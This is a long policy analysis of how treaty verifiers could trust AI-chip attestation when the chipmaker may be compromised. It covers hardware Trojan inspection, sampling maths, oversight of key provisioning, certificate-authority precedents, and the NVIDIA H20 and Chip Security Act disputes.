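Inspectors can still find undeclared chips inside the declared data centre if the agreement lets them open locked rooms and sealed boxes. Power meters also help. Scher and Thiergart equate one megawatt with roughly 1,000 H100s, so a site with 90,000 declared chips should draw about 90 megawatts. If it draws 100, the prover would need to explain the difference. Meters can't detect boxed chips, which draw no power, so inspectors also need the right to open boxes. With that right, they could have established whether Megaspeed's 50,000 uncounted GPUs were still in their packaging.

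Ten thousand chips hidden outside the declared sites would need about 10 megawatts, and the prover could split them among ten buildings using about one megawatt each. According to Scher and Thiergart, thousands to tens of thousands of data centres use more than a megawatt. They think searching for hidden data centres would be difficult and would rather track the chips through a registry that lists each chip's owner and location and is updated with every sale. Inspectors can check the entries by visiting the listed addresses, but they would have no address for a chip that was never registered.

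### Looking at the silicon

A chip that passes every test in the data centre could still contain a circuit the verifier doesn't know about. The circuit might report the approved firmware hashes whatever the chip is running, or make the key generator predictable. Engineers call a hidden malicious change like this a hardware Trojan. It can lie dormant until a particular value arrives, so ordinary testing is unlikely to set it off. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Flashbots estimates that recognising a 64-bit trigger value takes more than 400.

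The most detailed way to look for such a circuit destroys the chip. A laboratory removes the packaging, strips the chip layer by layer, and photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which can show individual transistors. Baker and colleagues note that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and suggest saving time by photographing all the layers at once, each on a separate copy of the chip. At $25,000 per chip, the price assumed earlier, 100 copies would cost $2.5 million. This shortcut works for a change in every chip, but it could easily miss a change in only a few, because the laboratory sees just one layer of each copy.

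The laboratory could also scan only the part of the chip that handles the key. But Baker and colleagues point out that leading AI chips such as NVIDIA's don't have a region reserved for security functions. Inspectors would first have to work out which circuits can access the key.

Infrared imaging leaves the chip intact. Silicon becomes transparent to light at wavelengths above about 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors still respond faintly just below that. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used cameras without their infrared-blocking filters to photograph chips through the back while they were still on their circuit boards. Each pixel covered one to two micrometres. This resolution is enough to count the major blocks and to measure a memory to within a few rows or columns, but a single logic gate in a 28-nanometre chip is smaller than one pixel.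 The back of the chip has to be exposed, so inspectors would have to remove the heat sink from a data-centre GPU.

Laser scanning can improve on this, but it is slow. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) put the time to scan a whole chip with conventional scanners at between several hours and tens of days. High-energy X-rays can show the pattern of transistors without damaging the chip, but Huang notes that they need a building-sized light source. The verifier would also have to trust everyone who handled the chip on the way there and back.

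Huang proposes combining infrared images with self-tests, in which the chip checks its own logic. A compromised chip can fake the results only with extra circuits. If the designers make the test hard enough to fake, those circuits become large enough to show up in an infrared image. The designers have to plan for this from the start, so the method doesn't help with H100s that are already installed.

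Some changes add no circuits. A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, small amounts of other elements in the silicon, and altering them can change what a circuit does without moving any wires. Experts differ on whether inspectors can see this. Huang says that most methods miss it, including electron microscopy, while Flashbots says that destructive methods have caught it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, explain most of the disagreement by noting that special microscope techniques can make dopants visible, but that using them evenly across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. A verifier might reasonably use them on the key circuit alone, because Flashbots thinks the hardest changes to find by infrared may be doping changes that make a PUF's key easier to guess.

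### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

The best public evidence on how well electron microscopy works comes from the 2023 paper *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips with features of different sizes. Designers build such chips from cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one logical operation. One team added four cells to each chip and replaced six. The other team photographed the lowest layer of each chip from the back and used software to compare every cell with the design.

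| Feature size | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the chip with the smallest features. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so they altered the design files and looked for mismatches between the files and the chips. This is a fair test of the comparison, but they placed the changes at random, and a real attacker would choose the positions more carefully.

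Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same photographs with a better method. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples into a clean reference picture, then compared the positions of the tiny vertical connections inside each cell. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed. But on the 65-nanometre chip, bright spots in the photographs produced more than 5,000 false alarms.

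In all four chips, some cells with different functions looked the same or almost the same, and better photographs may not solve this problem. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs that the researchers' method couldn't tell apart, and the researchers expect the problem to get worse as features shrink. In a simulated design, swapping a handful of such cells was enough to break a processor's security.

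A chipmaker can avoid the problem by not using the cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues tried this on a 28-nanometre design, the chip grew by only 0.013%. But the chipmaker has to make this change before production, and a verifier who suspects the chipmaker would need to make it a condition of the agreement.

An H100 would be much harder to inspect than these chips. NVIDIA has it made in a process sold as "4N", several generations after 28 nanometres. The 28-nanometre chip covered just under one square millimetre, and one microscope took 36 hours to photograph it. At that speed, the H100's 800 square millimetres would take about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, for one layer. At the 28-nanometre chip's false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would also produce about 245,000 false alarms. But a security block the size of Caliptra, about a quarter of a square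 millimetre, would take little more than nine hours to photograph. Inspecting the key circuit therefore looks practical, but inspecting the whole GPU doesn't.

### What to compare the chip with

A photograph of a circuit is useful only if the inspectors know what the circuit should look like. They could compare the chip with a trusted example, which engineers call a golden chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes this as the usual procedure. But if the chipmaker is under suspicion, the inspectors may have no trusted source for a golden chip. They could instead compare many chips with each other and pick out the odd ones, but this fails if the chipmaker has put the same hidden circuit in all of them.

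The alternative is to compare the chip with its design. Designers describe the chip's logic in code, which software turns into a list of gates and wires and then into a layout, the detailed picture that the factory prints. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier who distrusts the designer has to check that the silicon matches the layout, that the layout matches the list of gates, and that the design is free of backdoors. The experiment on the four chips tested only whether the silicon matched the layout, on the assumption that the designer was honest.

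A verifier can't simply rerun the design software to see whether it produces the same layout. According to Baker and colleagues, the software may give a different result each time, and a single design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. It may be easier to work backwards from the layout to the gates, which companies already do when they investigate faulty chips or patent disputes.

Getting the layout is a legal problem as well as a technical one. Flashbots explains that factories keep their process details secret and that their confidentiality agreements prevent chipmakers from publishing layouts. The most advanced process with openly published details is at 130 nanometres. As a compromise, the factory could let a committee see the layout and confirm that a photographed chip matches it. One honest member could expose a false match, but the factory would choose the members. Baker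 and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the design of leading AI chips, so showing the designs to inspectors might harm the chipmaker less than it fears.

Inspectors who have the layout but no explanation of it can show that the factory printed what the chipmaker sent. If the layout contains the false key generator described earlier, whose keys the designer can recompute, every photograph of the chip will still match the layout. Only someone who can read the design will notice that the circuit isn't what the chipmaker says it is.

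Cankaya doubts that even full access would be enough, and treats any chip made abroad as untrusted even after inspection. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and according to the paper they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's doubt seems right if the verifier needs proof that nothing is hidden. But the paper also argues that a party that wants to cheat secretly will hold back when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Inspection can meet that lower standard if the verifier examines enough chips.

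### How many chips to destroy

Suppose a fraction f of the chips contains a hidden change. A chip picked at random is clean with probability 1 − f, and n such chips are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n. To find at least one altered chip with probability p, the verifier has to examine about

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

chips. For a 95% chance of success in a fleet of 100,000, the numbers are:

| Altered chips | Share of the fleet | Chips to destroy | Cost at $25,000 each |
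|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 | $0.7 million |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 | $7.5 million |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 | $75 million |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 | $2.4 billion |

(The formula treats the fleet as endless, which makes little difference in the first three rows. In the last row, the verifier simply has to destroy 95% of the chips.)

The costs exclude laboratory work. Still, the upper rows are encouraging, because a prover needs thousands of chips to train a forbidden model. A factory also prints its chips from shared templates, so a change to the layout normally appears in many of them.

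The same formula applies to non-destructive on-site checks. If 10,000 of the declared keys are extra keys, inspectors can pick 29 keys at random and ask to see their chips. They have a 95% chance of picking at least one extra key, and the visit takes an afternoon instead of 26 days. This works well as a surprise inspection between full counts.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory always recognises an altered chip. If it recognises only half of them, the verifier has to replace f with f/2, and the required sample grows from 299 chips to 598. If the attacker has swapped cells that look identical, the laboratory would miss the change in every chip, however many it destroyed.

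The last row of the table matters when one chip is more important than the rest. For example, the verifier might buy a few H100s to repeat the prover's calculations. If the chipmaker altered one of those before delivery, a random sample of 299 chips from all 100,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. The verifier could destroy that chip to examine it, but would then need a replacement.

### Inspectors chosen by lot

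Flashbots has proposed a procedure that would make it harder to aim an altered chip at a particular customer. It works like this:

1. The seller enters each new chip in a public registry under its public key. Inspectors and buyers register too, and inspectors may have to put down a deposit.
2. A lottery assigns the chips, or a sample of them, to inspectors.
3. The inspectors publish signed reports. If a chip fails, a second inspector examines it. Some of the chips that pass go back for another inspection, to catch inspectors who are careless or corrupt.
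4. A second lottery assigns the approved chips to buyers.

The seller doesn't know in advance who will inspect a chip or who will receive it. A remote user can later look up the chip's key in the registry. Flashbots also suggests secretly adding chips that should fail, to test the inspectors, and letting whistleblowers put down money to have a particular chip examined.

The proposal has gaps, most of which Flashbots acknowledges. It leaves open who chooses the inspectors and who settles disputes about failed chips. The lotteries limit collusion but can't prevent it. If half the inspectors work for the chipmaker, half the altered chips in the first round will pass.

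The procedure also needs a way to inspect chips without destroying them, since the buyers want to use them afterwards. Infrared imaging is the leading candidate, but it can't resolve single gates. It also requires the back of the chip to be exposed, which rules out some of the coatings and meshes that protect against tampering. If somebody adds that protection after the inspection, the next inspector can check the protection but not the chip underneath.

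Destructive inspection would give sharper pictures, but Flashbots points out that nothing ties the pictures to a particular chip. A dishonest inspector could photograph a doctored chip and blame the manufacturer. Two states could reduce this risk by challenging the chip together, recording its key, and keeping it in sight until the laboratory has finished. They still could not repeat the examination, because it destroys the chip.

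For a treaty, the lotteries would work best with new chips. The 100,000 H100s in the example already have an owner, so the verifier can only sample them in the prover's data centers. Both states should contribute to the random numbers so that neither can control which chips are picked.

### What the microscope can't show

Suppose the chipmaker hands over the full design, the inspectors understand it, and the key circuits in 299 randomly chosen chips match it. The verifier can then be fairly confident that few of the remaining chips have altered key circuits. Whether the inspection also provides evidence about copies of the keys depends on how the keys got into the chips.

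If the design has the chip generate its own key and provides no way to extract it, a match is good evidence that nobody copied the key in the factory. But a match doesn't show whether copies exist if a machine in the factory wrote the key into the chip. An inspector with a good enough microscope might read the key from the fuses, but the fuses would look the same whether or not the chipmaker kept a copy. Bellemare therefore lists two separate assumptions behind today's secure chips: that the manufacturer built the chip as designed, and that the secret didn't leak during manufacturing.

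Many chips may fall between these cases. A chip might generate its own key but have a test connection that the factory disables before shipping the chip. Inspectors would find the connection in the design and see that it no longer works, but they couldn't tell whether somebody had used it to read the key before the factory disabled it.

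## What can oversight of key provisioning settle?

Oversight of key provisioning puts observers in the rooms where chips get their keys and certificates. The verifier could send them, or a body that both states accept. An observer might notice somebody reading out a chip's key, which a microscope couldn't show afterwards. Besides guarding the keys, the observers can count the certificates and the chips, so the verifier no longer has to trust the chipmaker's totals.

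### Following a key through the factory

Suppose a factory makes a million good AI chips in a year. Suppose also that each chip gets its device key at a test station, a machine that powers up the chip and checks that it works.

The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), an industry specification, leaves out the usual challenge during key provisioning because the chip doesn't yet contain anything the certificate authority can rely on. It instead requires a trusted facility with a secure channel between the chip and the authority. The authority therefore signs whichever public key arrives over the cable, and if a laptop is connected in place of the chip, the result is an extra certified key that doesn't belong to any chip. The observers' most basic job is to check that there's a chip in the socket.

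They also want the chip to generate its own key. Nobody can watch this happen inside the silicon, but the observers can insist on the right order of events. The factory should close the test connections to the key store first, and only then tell the chip to generate a key. If it closes them afterwards, a 48-byte secret could leave the chip among megabytes of test results. A recorder on the cable can confirm the order, provided the observers can decrypt what passes over it. (Whether the command really closes the connections depends on the circuit, which somebody has to inspect separately.)

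According to the Open Compute Project, factories often prefer to inject keys rather than have each chip generate its own, because outside machines generate keys faster and can test for flaws that show up only across many devices. It cites researchers who factored RSA keys from certified smart cards, but still recommends that each chip generate its own key. Speed seems a weak reason to inject keys into a $25,000 chip. Even if generating a key inside the chip took an extra second, a million chips would need only about 12 more days on a single test station. The observers can also test the million public keys together for repeats and patterns when the chips generate their own keys.

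The specification requires the manufacturer to report which method it uses: the chip generates everything, the factory injects a starting secret from which the chip derives its key, or the factory injects both the secret and the key. A verifier should ask for this statement before it sends observers. If the factory uses injection, the observers have to guard the machine that makes the secrets and every computer connected to it, which is much harder.

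Once the chip has a key, only the public half should come out. Apple says that in its own devices, the Secure Enclave generates the key, and Apple collects the public half during manufacturing and certifies it. The observers should see a short message with a public key of fixed length, a serial number and little else. But anyone who can predict the random number used in a common type of elliptic-curve signature can calculate the secret key from the signature, so a dishonest design could leak the key to its designer through a signature that looks normal to anyone watching the cable.

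The public key then goes to the factory's authority, which holds its own key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key. The Open Compute Project calls for auditing the number of certificates each authority signs. The observers need the module's log, a copy of every certificate, and a seal on the module whenever they leave. They also need to know where backups of the authority's key are kept. A factory usually has one in case the module breaks, and someone who loads it into another module can sign certificates that never appear in the first module's log.

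Finally, the specification recommends auditing the quantities of both finished and scrapped chips. A scrapped chip may still be useful, since chipmakers routinely switch off faulty parts of a chip and sell the rest. So the observers should count the rejects and watch them being shredded. If a chip comes back from rework with a new key, they should check that the chipmaker revokes the old key's certificate.

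### A hundred certificates too many

At the end of the year, the signing module's log contains 1,000,400 certificates. The factory has shipped 1,000,000 good chips. Its records show 300 cases of rework in which the same chip received a second certificate, and no certified chips went to scrap. That leaves

1,000,400 − 1,000,000 − 300 = 100 unexplained certificates.

There may be an innocent explanation, such as a test station that crashed just after the authority signed. But the 100 keys could also be in a file on somebody's laptop, or in 100 real chips that someone secretly diverted.

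The observers can act before they find out which. If they have matched certificates to chips by public key, they know which 100 certificates are left over. The verifier can then refuse those keys from that point on, which makes them useless if they were extras.

Comparing only the totals would be much weaker, because errors can cancel. If 100 good chips had missed certification and the chipmaker had signed 200 extra keys, the total would still be 1,000,400, with only 100 unexplained. A chipmaker could also hide the discrepancy by claiming 400 cases of rework instead of 300. The observers should therefore ask to see the chip in every case of rework, or at least in a random sample of cases, before the chips ship.

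Undeclared chips are harder to detect, because a chip bound for a secret site doesn't need a certificate. To find them, observers have to count the wafers entering the factory, the chips shipped and the rejects destroyed. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a standard wafer, the disc of silicon on which the factory prints them, so 20,000 wafers carry about 1.2 million chips. If the factory ships a million good ones, there should be about 200,000 rejects. To divert 10,000 working chips, someone would have to label them as rejects and keep them out of the shredder, which would then receive 5% fewer chips than expected. The observers should notice that, but a 1% error in counting rejects would hide 2,000 chips.

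| Kind of cheating | Would the observers notice? |
|---|---|
| Extra keys signed by the observed module | Yes, as certificates without chips |
| Certified chips diverted before shipping | Yes, as certificates without shipped chips |
| Chips diverted before certification | Only by counting wafers and rejects |
| Extra keys signed by a second authority, or with a backup of the first one's key | No |
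| Chips made at a site with no observers | No |
| A random-number circuit with a hidden weakness | No, because every step looks correct |

The second authority is a realistic worry, since NVIDIA has several authorities at each facility that makes its switch trays. The verifier can address this by accepting only the keys on the observers' own list. This also rejects keys from an unobserved site, but it does nothing about undeclared chips made there. Nor does the list expose a weak random-number circuit, so somebody still has to examine the design.

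### An observer at Apple

The closest thing to such oversight in the AI industry is at Apple, which designs its own chips and uses them in servers for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. A user's device sends data only to servers with a valid certificate. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a server gets one. During manufacturing, Apple inventories the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the case and activates a tamper switch. The server gets its certificate only after it reaches the data centre and several Apple teams check it again using independent records, while an observer not affiliated with Apple monitors the process.

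Apple also pays for an outside audit. Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers the year to April 30, 2026, and concludes that Apple's controls over the provisioning system were effective. It includes Apple's description of the signing ceremonies, each of which can cover thousands of servers. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part, and each server must pass five checks. The ceremony also includes a check that the offline signing modules haven't issued certificates outside the ceremonies, which a verifier concerned about extra keys would want to know.

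Apple publishes a new report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. But under a notice in the Ernst & Young report, only a few named groups may rely on it. The auditors also didn't examine the physical security that three outside companies provide at some of the data centres. A treaty verifier would need an audit it was allowed to rely on, preferably by an auditor Apple hadn't hired.

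The bigger limit is that the observer watches finished servers, but the certificate covers keys that depend on a secret already inside the chip. If somebody had copied that secret when the chip was made, the server would still match its photographs and pass the checks.

In 2026 Apple began extending the system to servers with NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* mentions two protections against tampering in the supply chain. Apple keeps a ledger of all the hardware and can add entries but not remove them, and the most sensitive components must pass attestation under at least two roots from independent companies. The announcement doesn't mention anyone observing how NVIDIA's chips get their keys. If a company can't send observers, requiring two roots is a sensible substitute, because a cheat would need help from two suppliers. It gives a treaty verifier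 less assurance if both suppliers answer to the same government.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, provides a much more open precedent. Computers can check that its answers are genuine by following a chain of signatures up to a single key, the root domain key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates this key through an affiliate in two secure facilities.

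Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), staff can't activate the key without three of seven officers from separate organisations unaffiliated with the operator. Each officer controls a smart card for the signing module. The policy sets the PIN of every card to 11223344, so the protection comes from who holds the cards.

The ceremonies are public and broadcast live, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025), though only a few people can attend in person. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) shows what an outsider can check afterwards. At that ceremony, held in California on August 12, 2026, staff signed the keys for the next quarter and destroyed two old signing modules. The published records include the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing logs, the signing computer's operating system, and a certificate for the destroyed parts.

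In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the outside officers describes the work. The officers check seals, bags and serial numbers and confirm that staff follow the script, but they never handle the secret key. They can't see inside the signing module either, so they depend on its manufacturer much as a verifier depends on the chipmaker.

A chipmaker could copy most of this for its root key and the keys just below it, which it seldom uses. Three officers can't attend a separate signing for each of a million chips a year, but batches like Apple's could avoid this. The factory could collect public keys all week, and an offline module could sign them on Friday in front of the observers. A week's production would be about 19,000 keys, which would take 19 seconds to sign at a millisecond each. Each chip would wait a few days for its certificate. A broken safe lock once delayed a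 root ceremony by two days, and a similar delay would be tolerable here.

### Audits of web certificate authorities

Websites need millions of certificates, so the authorities that issue them work at a scale closer to a chipmaker's. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the industry's common rules, require independent audits to cover an authority's whole working life in unbroken periods of at most a year. The authority must publish each audit report, normally within three months.

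The rules also ban the web's equivalent of key injection. An authority may not generate a website's key pair or certify one it generated. It must also reject keys with known flaws, including those from the faulty Infineon library that affected Estonia's identity cards.

These auditors mostly examine an authority's systems and records, and don't watch the signing module all year. The authority itself must check a random sample of at least 3% of its new certificates every quarter, but a sample of that size can easily miss a small number of false ones. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that the authority Fina CA issued without permission for one of Cloudflare's addresses between February 2024 and August 2025. A 3% sample has only about a 31% chance of including any of the twelve. Cloudflare learned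 of the certificates from outside reports, some posted on a mailing list about public certificate logs, and found no evidence that attackers had used them.

The CA/Browser Forum's rules also let a certificate authority depart from a requirement that conflicts with local law, but only as far as the law demands. The authority must publish the change and the law behind it before issuing certificates under the changed requirement. That's reasonable for ordinary legal conflicts. But a government that ordered extra keys to cheat on a treaty would presumably also order the chipmaker to keep quiet, so the verifier would need observers present during key provisioning as well as a duty to disclose.

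### Chips made before the observers arrived

For chips already in use, neither oversight of provisioning nor enrolment can rule out that someone copied the keys at manufacture. If oversight begins in January 2028 and the prover's 100,000 H100s left the factory in 2023, observers can interview staff and read old logs, but they can't watch the production run. Estonia's investigators faced the same problem with the identity cards.

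IANA considers a new root domain key compromised, and bars it from use, if anyone loses track of a smart card or backup module carrying it to a facility, even if there is no sign of theft. A similar rule for AI chips would disqualify all 100,000 H100s. A treaty would more likely allow the older chips for some years, subject them to more frequent inspections, and require new purchases to come from observed production.

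Software that checks certificates should be able to distinguish chips provisioned under oversight from older ones. When oversight begins, the chipmaker could generate a new signing key in front of witnesses and use it only for chips whose provisioning the observers saw. Browser makers already do something similar. From July 2026, Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) requires any root key that an authority submits for inclusion in Mozilla's products to be less than five years old. It also clarifies what auditors must cover, including the ceremony that creates the key. A chipmaker would also have to ensure that the new key is never used to certify old chips. Otherwise a chip from 2023 could be sent back, supposedly for rework, and given a certificate that made its old key look new.

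How long the problem lasts depends on what the prover buys. If its computing power doubled every year, chips from before 2028 would provide at most an eighth of the total after three years. If it kept the fleet at 100,000 and replaced only the 5% that failed each year, about 60% of the chips would still be from before 2028 after ten years.

Gaps in the oversight cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the observers missed one week, about 19,000 new chips would receive their keys unobserved, nearly twice as many as the secret site held in the earlier examples.

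### What a chipmaker might object to

No AI chipmaker is publicly known to let outside observers watch its chips get their keys. Apple's observer watches a later stage, when certificates are issued to finished servers. A state that asked to watch the earlier stage would probably be asking for something new, and the company would have reasonable objections.

Trade secrets would probably come first. An observer who counts wafers, rejects and good chips learns the factory's yield (the share of chips that work), which competitors would like to know. But the observers could give the verifier only the list of certified keys and the number of unexplained certificates, and keep the rest under seal unless something failed to match. Mozilla is moving towards a similar compromise. It says ordinary audit reports give only limited visibility into an authority's controls, so for audit periods starting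 from July 2027 it will require detailed reports that include the auditor's tests, the results and any exceptions. It expects to read them only when needed, for example after an incident. The list of keys would still show how many chips the company made, but its published sales figures probably give a fair idea of that already.

Access is harder to arrange, because the factory usually belongs to another company and may make a competitor's chips on the next production line. The observers need to see only the test stations, the signing module, the shredder, and the doors through which wafers and chips pass. Signing in weekly batches would help, since the module could then be kept outside the factory. If chips generated their keys only after leaving the factory, observers would need even less access, but the chipmaker would have to design the chips that way.

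The cost of observing key provisioning looks small. Keeping two observers at one post around the clock takes about ten full-time staff. At $200,000 each, that is $2 million a year, or $2 per chip if a million chips are made each year. Even 20 such posts would add $40 to the price of a $25,000 chip.

Government interference is harder to address. Both facilities that hold the root domain key are in the United States, and APNIC raises the concern that government action could keep the outside officers from reaching them. The prover's government could do the same to observers at a factory on its territory. The verifier would at least know the date the observers had to leave, and could refuse any key certified after that date.

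## How far do plans for verifying AI agreements depend on the chipmaker?

How much the chipmaker's remaining powers matter depends partly on whom it might use them for.

A chipmaker that sides with the prover could certify extra keys, hand over key copies or leave chips out of its sales records.

A chipmaker that sides with the verifier is a threat to the prover. With a copy of a chip's key, it could sign a report showing forbidden firmware on a chip that never ran it. It could also release firmware that secretly reveals where the chips are or shuts them down. The possibility of forgery also hurts an honest verifier, because a prover that has cheated can claim that the chipmaker forged the evidence, and a third state couldn't tell from the signature whether that was true.

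A chipmaker that wants to stay neutral may still have to obey its government. It can challenge a public law in court, and its customers can read the law. A secret order is more dangerous to a treaty because the other state may never learn of it.

An insider with access to a provisioner key can act without the company's approval. Senior people can also come under suspicion. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, which builds servers around NVIDIA's chips, with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

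### The H20 dispute

In 2025 China publicly voiced suspicion that NVIDIA was serving the United States. The dispute concerned the H20, a less powerful AI chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules.

On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA and told it to explain the H20 chip's security risks and submit proof, as Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. It didn't identify a particular backdoor. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned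 that foreign manufacturers might plant backdoors during design and production.

NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). The following week it published a longer denial in English and Chinese, which also urged American policymakers to drop the idea of backdoors (Taipei Times, 2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such features a gift to hackers and says they would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with an escrow system that gave the government access to the keys, which NVIDIA says undermined users' confidence.

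NVIDIA's denials concern remote access and control, which is what China had asked about. They don't cover the powers that matter most for attestation, which are certifying extra keys and keeping copies of the device keys. NVIDIA could do either even if every H20 were free of backdoors.

It's also hard to see what proof NVIDIA could have submitted, since documents describing a chip can't show that the silicon contains nothing else. China chose to avoid the risk. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that by August 12 China had urged local companies not to use the H20, especially for government work.

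Lost sales can cost a chipmaker far more than legal penalties. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for NVIDIA at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). But when the American memory-chip maker Micron failed a Chinese security review in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The cost of the H20 dispute to NVIDIA is less clear. President Trump had agreed to let NVIDIA sell the chip in China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, but The Information reported months later that NVIDIA had sold none under that arrangement because the US government had never published the rule.

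### Suspicion from both sides

Later events gave some support to China's claim that the technology existed. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced software for monitoring a data centre's GPUs. PC Gamer, citing an agency report, says NVIDIA had built location tracking that draws on the chips' confidential-computing features. This shows that attestation can also help to locate a chip, though the software isn't a backdoor, because customers must choose to install it.

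Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require chipmakers to verify the location of their advanced chips. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, and in July Senator Banks's office said in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include it. NVIDIA's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, NVIDIA's own staff said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

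Supporters of the act reject the comparison with a backdoor. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the act may not be construed as requiring one. A chipmaker could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could require one later. Foster had already told Reuters of a plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and now intends to propose licences that a chip must have before it can connect. A foreign state could worry about a kill switch even if it believed NVIDIA was honest, since NVIDIA would only be obeying the law.

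NVIDIA has also come under suspicion in Washington, for the opposite reason. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with someone said to have ties to Chinese intelligence, and returned less than two weeks later. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, and the board said his return posed no national security risk. According to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026), the episode has stirred debate over whether the United States does enough to keep advanced chips from China.

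Within 16 months, people in both capitals had suspected the same company of helping the other side. A ten-year agreement would have to survive similar changes in how each state sees the chipmaker.

### Trusting the chip

Attestation is easier to defend when the verifier and the chipmaker are on the same side. Under the Chip Security Act, the verifier is the US government, the chipmaker is an American company, and the suspected cheats are smugglers, who can't order NVIDIA to sign anything. Foster says much of the tracking technology is already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts who spoke to Reuters agreed. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have also used confidential computing in a pilot of confidential safety tests, and none of them needed to assume that the chipmaker was working for an enemy.

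Baker and colleagues say that security features inside AI chips could give the verifier of a treaty between rivals the clearest view of what the chips compute, but that these features face "severe, unsolved" security challenges. Some of these challenges are ordinary weaknesses. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of the TPM, which had a high security certification. NVIDIA uses the same type of security chip in its switch trays. Flaws in the silicon usually can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

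Distrusting the designer also makes key management a problem, because someone has to generate the chips' secret keys safely and stop the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to revoke the designer's firmware key and let the verifier approve firmware instead. They also suggest that both states start up an approved system together and record its measurements, so they don't have to accept the designer's reference values.

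Revoking and replacing a firmware signing key is useful, but it works only if the chip's permanent start-up code enforces the revocation, and the chipmaker wrote that code. Changing the signing key also doesn't protect against copied device keys. Baker and colleagues say revocation keeps a stolen key from creating a permanent vulnerability. That is true of a signing key that the states can replace, but not of an H100's permanent device key.

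### Adding other layers

Baker and colleagues would therefore use attestation as one of six largely independent layers. Two more use separate equipment: devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

These other layers don't rely on evidence from the chip itself. If the prover fills part of its data centre with cheap computers that hold extra keys, the recorders will detect no AI work there and the meters will show too little power. If it uses copied keys to hide forbidden training on 10,000 declared chips, the traffic won't match the work it has declared. The verifier can notice the cheating even if it never learns that the keys were false.

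The chipmaker still has some influence here. A power reading is hard to interpret unless the verifier knows how much computing the chip can do, and Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer might publish false performance figures. If H100s were secretly 10% faster than specified, 100,000 of them could do the declared work and have the capacity of 10,000 ordinary H100s left over. To check the figures, the verifier could compare the chips with ones it already understands, or examine the silicon.

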